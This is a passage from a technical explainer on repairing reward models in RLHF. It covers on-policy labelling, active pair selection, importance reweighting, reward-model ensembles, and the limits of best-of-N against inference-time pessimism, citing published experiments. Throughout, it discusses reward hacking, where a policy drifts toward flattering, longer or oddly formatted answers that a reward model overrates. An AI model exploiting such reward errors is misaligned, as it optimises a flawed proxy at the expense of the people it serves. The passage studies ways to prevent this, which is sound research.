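Matching the fourth on-policy round would take about 265 batches from the first policy. But with batches a quarter of the size, $a$ would double and the first bound would be 4.0, worse than the starting distance, so the argument would not show any improvement. The first batch has to be large enough to learn something from despite poor coverage. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more labels early, when coverage is bad, and late, when the aim is precision. Their constants are too large for planning how many labels to collect. Even in a favourable setting, one factor in the required sample size exceeds 2,800.

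Their experiments fit the theory. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on general chat prompts and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The starting model scored 32.0%. Three passes over a fixed dataset raised this to 41.3%, while three rounds with fresh responses raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%. On a summarisation task, averaged over five runs, performance stalled early and fell after the first pass when training on fixed data, but kept improving with on-policy training.

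The chat experiment used a fixed reward model, ArmoRM, as its labeller. So it shows that a policy learns more from fresh responses when a labeller can judge them, but it doesn't test whether refitting repairs a reward model. If ArmoRM overrates a kind of response, every new batch of labels repeats the mistake.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Even with on-policy sampling, most votes can go to differences that earlier votes have settled. In the earlier example, 99 of 100 comparisons tested a cited source, and the single vote on a false claim had a 27% chance of favouring it. Splitting the 100 votes evenly between the two cuts the chance that a majority favours the false claim to well below 0.1%. The standard error on the weight of a source rises from 0.20 to 0.28, but a mistake about sources loses only 0.1 points.

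An active rule finds this split by requesting a label for the pair whose difference is most uncertain. For a pair with feature difference $z$, Xiong and colleagues measure uncertainty as $u(z)=\sqrt{z^{\top}A^{-1}z}$. This is the earlier measure of how unusual a pair is, except that $A$ sums $z_i z_i^{\top}$ over past comparisons instead of averaging, and includes a regularisation term $\lambda I$. A lemma they quote limits how often a newly chosen pair can have a large $u$. With $\lambda=1$ and feature differences of length at most 1, $u$ starts no higher than 1 and can exceed 0.5 for at most about 23 newly chosen pairs per feature. With 1,000 features, a developer who always labels the most uncertain pair would therefore have every possible pair below 0.5 after about 23,000 comparisons. Random sampling doesn't guarantee this, because it may never vary some of the features.

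The most uncertain response could be gibberish, which would waste a labeller's time. Xiong and colleagues' version uses the second policy to find responses that differ from the main policy's in uncertain ways, but keeps its KL divergence from the main policy within a limit set by that same uncertainty. If the existing data already cover the good responses, they skip the search and draw the second response from the reference policy.

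A score gap near zero is a poor substitute for this measure, because the pair may already be a well-established tie after a thousand votes, and another vote would then add little.

Kim and colleagues go further and work out a sampling plan before training. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, chosen to keep the largest prediction uncertainty small. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on how well the initial policy covers the target. The plan requires solving an optimisation problem over the possible responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for ordinary text, and they didn't test it in their experiments. A developer could apply the idea to a list of candidate responses for each prompt, but it would then cover only those responses.

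### Scores from successive reward models

Refitting produces a new reward model whose scores may not be comparable with the old one's. Suppose the old model scores two answers 2.0 and 1.0, and the new one scores them 5.1 and 4.1. Both models fit the votes equally well because the gap between the answers is the same. But the average score would rise by 3.1 points with no change in the answers, and a threshold of 3 that used to reject both answers would now accept both.

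One common convention subtracts the reference policy's average score, so that the starting policy has an average reward of zero. This subtracts the same constant for every prompt, so it fixes the overall level, but each prompt's offset can still change. Subtracting a separate average for each prompt would make scores comparable over time, but it would also discard the differences between prompts that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found useful for filtering.

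Score gaps should carry over from one reward model to another better than score levels do. If the Bradley-Terry model is right and both reward models have enough data on a pair, they should give it about the same gap. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the gap depends on which policy supplied the comparisons, as Munos and colleagues showed. A developer who drops the old data, as Kim and colleagues' algorithm does in each round, risks losing accuracy on older kinds of text. Keeping all the comparisons, as Xiong and colleagues do, reduces that risk.

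A fixed set of response pairs, each with several human votes, would show whether the meaning of a score gap changes between reward models. The developer scores the set with every new model and compares the gaps with the votes. If a single temperature makes the new gaps fit the votes, only the scale has changed. If different kinds of prompt need different temperatures, old and new gaps no longer mean the same thing, and a limit tuned on the first model must be retuned.

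### Giving old comparisons new weights

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model without collecting anything. They multiply each comparison's loss by an importance weight, which is how much likelier the current policy is than the reference policy to write that pair:

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

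With unlimited data, the weighted loss equals the loss on pairs from the current policy. The labellers' choice rates don't appear in the weight because they don't depend on which policy generated the pair.

In the earlier case, labellers prefer 200-word answers to 100-word ones 73% of the time, and to 300-word ones just as often. Suppose they are indifferent between 100 and 300 words, and the reward model can only learn a score linear in length.

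| Answer length | Reference policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 60% | 10% |
| 200 words | 30% | 30% |
| 300 words | 10% | 60% |

A score fitted to the reference policy's pairs rises by 0.31 per 100 words, which pushes the policy toward still longer answers. The importance weights are 1/6 for pairs of 100- and 200-word answers, 6 for pairs of 200 and 300 words, and 1 for pairs of 100 and 300. With these weights, the fitted score falls by 0.31 per 100 words, which correctly favors shorter answers for a policy that mostly writes 300 words.

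Reweighting helps here because the score function is too simple to fit well everywhere, so it matters where it does. If the function could follow the curve, the fit would be the same with or without weights, given enough data. The reweighted fit is worse than the original on short answers, so score gaps between those answers also mean different things before and after the correction.

Weighting also reduces the amount of information in the data. Of 1,000 random pairs from the reference policy, 540 would have answers of different lengths. After weighting, these 540 carry about as much information as 127 equally weighted pairs, because 60 of them hold most of the total weight. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a largest weight of 6 can require 36 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

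If none of the pairs contains a 600-word answer, reweighting them cannot supply the missing votes. Formally, the method only requires that the reference policy give some probability to whatever the current policy writes, and a language model gives every text some probability. But a response that the reference policy writes once in a billion samples will almost certainly be missing from the 278,496 pairs in Ackermann and colleagues' dataset.

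The weights become unmanageable for text of realistic length. If each token is only 5% more likely under the current policy, a pair of 100-token responses gets a weight of about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore cap the ratio at 10 and then flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. The result is far from the correction in the theorem, because no comparison can count for more than 1.0023 times its original weight, and a pair that has become $10^{40}$ times less likely still keeps about 91% of its weight.

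The results are nonetheless good, as measured by win rates against the reference responses in each dataset. In the main experiments, the researchers used a Skywork reward model in place of human labellers and to judge the trained policies. They fitted a reward model, trained the policy, then twice refitted the reward model with new weights and continued training.

| Task and policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With reweighted reward models |
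|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B (mean of three runs) | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The improvement also appeared when GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the labels and the verdicts, with win rates of 57.0% and 70.4% on summaries.

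It is much less clear that the weights caused the gain, because Ackermann and colleagues also moved the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy at each stage. In a single run with the smallest model, ordinary training reached 59.6%, moving the reference alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came without any new reward model. Kim and colleagues explain that if the reward stays the same, $K$ stages of moving the reference multiply the original policy by $\exp(K\hat r/\beta)$. This is the same as dividing the KL coefficient $\beta$ by $K$, and the policy eventually collapses onto the highest-scoring response. Lowering $\beta$ in ordinary training helped, but less than the full method did.

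The experiment did not include a reward model refitted with equal weights as a control. A refitted model could make different mistakes from the one the policy has learned to exploit, which might help even without reweighting. The labels were also unusually clean because the higher-scoring response always won, so nobody could use them to check whether a score gap of 1 corresponds to the higher-scoring response winning 73% of votes.

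Changing reward models also causes a problem in PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in most of these runs. PPO trains a second network to predict the average reward, and that network has learned the old reward model's units and offsets. Ackermann and colleagues reset this network each time they changed the reward model. Refitting the reward model more often gave worse results, and they suspect this was because the reset network was still inaccurate in its first steps.

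### Subtracting uncertainty with an ensemble

The cautious approach keeps the data unchanged and lowers scores that the data don't support. An ensemble estimates this support by training several reward models from different random starts or on different samples of the comparisons. The models should agree on a score gap that the comparisons determine, but they give different gaps when the comparisons leave it undetermined.

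The numbers below are invented. They show how far four members score each response above the same ordinary response to the prompt.

| Response | Four members' gaps | Average | Standard deviation | Average minus one standard deviation | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| Strangely formatted answer | 3.0, 0.2, 2.4, −0.4 | 1.30 | 1.43 | −0.13 | −0.5 |
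| Flattering answer | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.07 | 1.93 | −1.0 |

Of the first two answers, the average picks the strange one and the cautious score picks the clear one. But the flattering answer wins under both rules because all four members overrate it. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found this problem in practice and concluded, in the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?*, that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Members that start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same votes share many of their errors, and disagreement between members can't reveal the errors they share.

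The table uses a common baseline because each member has its own arbitrary offset under each prompt. The raw scores could differ by several points even if all members agreed on every gap, so a developer who subtracted the spread of raw scores would penalise some prompts for no reason.

Training can use an uncertainty estimate in two ways. The simpler one lowers each response's score by its uncertainty and passes the result to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The other penalises the uncertainty of the policy's average features relative to a baseline policy. Xiong and colleagues prove a tighter bound for the second. If the baseline is the reference policy, then with high probability the trained policy is no worse than the reference policy, however poor the data are, because a policy has no uncertainty relative to itself. The proof assumes linear scores. The second penalty is also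 harder to compute because it depends on the whole policy rather than on single responses.

Ackermann and colleagues point out that ensembles address inaccurate scores but don't directly address distribution shift, so they could be combined with reweighting. An ensemble of reweighted models would at least show where the weighted data are too thin, because its members' scores would diverge there.

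### The limit on best-of-N

Uncertainty estimates aren't the only source of caution. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method can choose among a reference policy's responses if all it knows about the reward model is its average error. For one prompt, let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared difference between score and true reward over the reference policy's responses. Let the coverage of a better policy $\pi$ be

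$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

A policy that writes only the best 1% of the reference policy's responses, in their original proportions, has $C=100$. All of the reward model's error may lie in that 1%, where it would be $\sqrt{100}=10$ times the average error. Coverage therefore sets a limit, and Huang and colleagues prove that every method has cases in which it falls short of such a policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is 0.025 when $\varepsilon=0.01$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

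For reward models trained on comparisons, this error measure counts a prompt offset as an error, even though the offset changes no choice within the prompt. Unless the developer first aligns the average score with the average reward, the bound will make the reward model look worse than it is.

Best-of-N can miss the limit by a wide margin. It returns a given response at most $N$ times as often as the reference policy does, because the response first has to appear among the $N$ samples. Its average scoring error on the chosen responses can therefore be up to $\sqrt{N}$ times $\varepsilon$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on its loss is

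$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term is the risk of drawing no good candidate, and the second is the risk of choosing an overrated one. For $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$:

| Candidates | Too few good candidates | Overrated candidates | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

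The sum is smallest near $N=740$, where it is 0.41, about four times $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} = 0.1$. Better tuning can't always close this gap. Huang and colleagues construct cases with small $C$ in which best-of-N loses at least about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ whatever $N$ is, while the limit is about $\varepsilon$. This happens because raising $N$ finds better candidates but also makes the selection rely more on the highest scores.

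However, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ comes close to the limit if no response is much more likely under the better policy than under the reference policy. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses to a mathematics problem are correct, and the better policy writes only those, each 100 times as often. A few hundred candidates are then enough. Best-of-N does badly when the better policy puts a little probability on responses that the reference policy almost never writes, because those responses hardly change the average ratio between the two policies' probabilities but make the largest ratio enormous.

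### Choosing less greedily

Huang and colleagues' own method, inference-time pessimism, separates the two jobs. It samples from

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-t}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution and $t$ is whatever threshold makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the optimal policy under a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient $C$. The rule thus charges the policy for moving to where the reward model's errors could be large, without estimating the error of any particular response.

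The algorithm draws $N$ responses, scores them and finds $t$ from the sample. It then goes through the responses in random order, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score is above $t$, and outputs the first one it accepts.

Suppose the reference policy writes four responses equally often and $\beta=0.2$. The threshold comes out at 0.4.

| Score | Reference policy | Optimal policy with a KL penalty | Inference-time pessimism |
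|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25% | 86% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 12% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.0 | 25% | 1% | 0% |

The two rules give similar results on ordinary responses but differ on rare ones, because probability grows exponentially with the score under a KL penalty and only linearly under this rule. In an earlier example, the reference policy wrote a response once in a million times, the reward model overrated it by 2 points, and the optimal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$ wrote it 99.8% of the time. Under this rule, it would appear about 21 times in a million. The drawback is that the rule would limit the response just as much if it really were 2 points better.

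With the right $\beta$, the loss matches the limit up to a constant factor. For a fixed $\beta$, adding more samples never weakens the guarantee, so $N$ can be as large as the computing budget allows. But the right $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer doesn't know. It also depends on the size of the gaps, so for the same $\beta$, a prompt whose gaps are twice as large gets half as much caution.

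Huang and colleagues tested this on problems with known answers, using four reward models. For Phi-3-Mini, they compared their method, inference-time pessimism, at its best $\beta$ with best-of-8,192. The entries are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the model's ordinary responses, with inference-time pessimism first.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU, mathematics and chemistry | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
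| OASST (1.4B) | +0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | +3.4 / +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +5.6 / +4.1 | +14.3 / +7.6 | +18.4 / +15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.0 / +12.1 | +24.5 / +25.4 | +41.5 / +41.7 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +12.4 / +13.1 | +21.1 / +16.2 | +26.7 / +21.7 |

The cautious method is ahead in eight of twelve cases, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. It helps most clearly with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N made the answers worse than no selection. With Llama-RM, it gave no improvement. The comparison also favours the cautious method, since the researchers tuned $\beta$ but fixed $N$ at a very high value. They suspect that the differences are small because answers are either right or wrong, which is the exception where best-of-N is already close to the limit. Essays or full proofs would be a harder test.

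### What each repair costs

| Repair | New labels | Extra computation | Error it can reduce | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy comparisons | A batch in every round | Sampling and refitting | Missing votes on what the policy now writes | First batch too small, or better responses that no policy tries |
| Active selection | Fewer for the same precision | Uncertainty estimates for many candidates | Differences that the votes have neglected | Features missing from the uncertainty estimate |
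| Importance weights | None | 19% more training time in Ackermann and colleagues' test | A simple reward model fitted to the wrong region | Responses missing from the data |
| Ensemble | None | One training run and one scoring pass per member | Overrated responses on which members disagree | Errors that members share |
| Inference-time pessimism | None | Up to thousands of samples per prompt, much like best-of-N | Rare, large overestimates | Excellent but rare responses, and common errors |

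Only the first two add evidence about what people prefer. If labellers have never seen the kind of response that the policy now generates, reweighting can't help and caution can only steer the policy away from such responses, which may be the right choice until new votes are collected. Importance weights are most useful when the relevant comparisons exist but are outnumbered, and when the developer knows which policy generated the responses, since the formula uses that policy's probabilities.

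None of these methods removes a bias that all the labels share. If each extra 100 words adds 0.4 to the log odds of winning regardless of content, collecting new votes gives a more precise estimate of that 0.4, and reweighting the votes doesn't remove it. Every member of an ensemble learns it too, so the members agree and the uncertainty looks small. Inference-time pessimism slows the drift toward long answers but doesn't change its direction. Kim and colleagues assume an exact labeller because their method would otherwise converge quickly to the labeller's preferences, including any errors.
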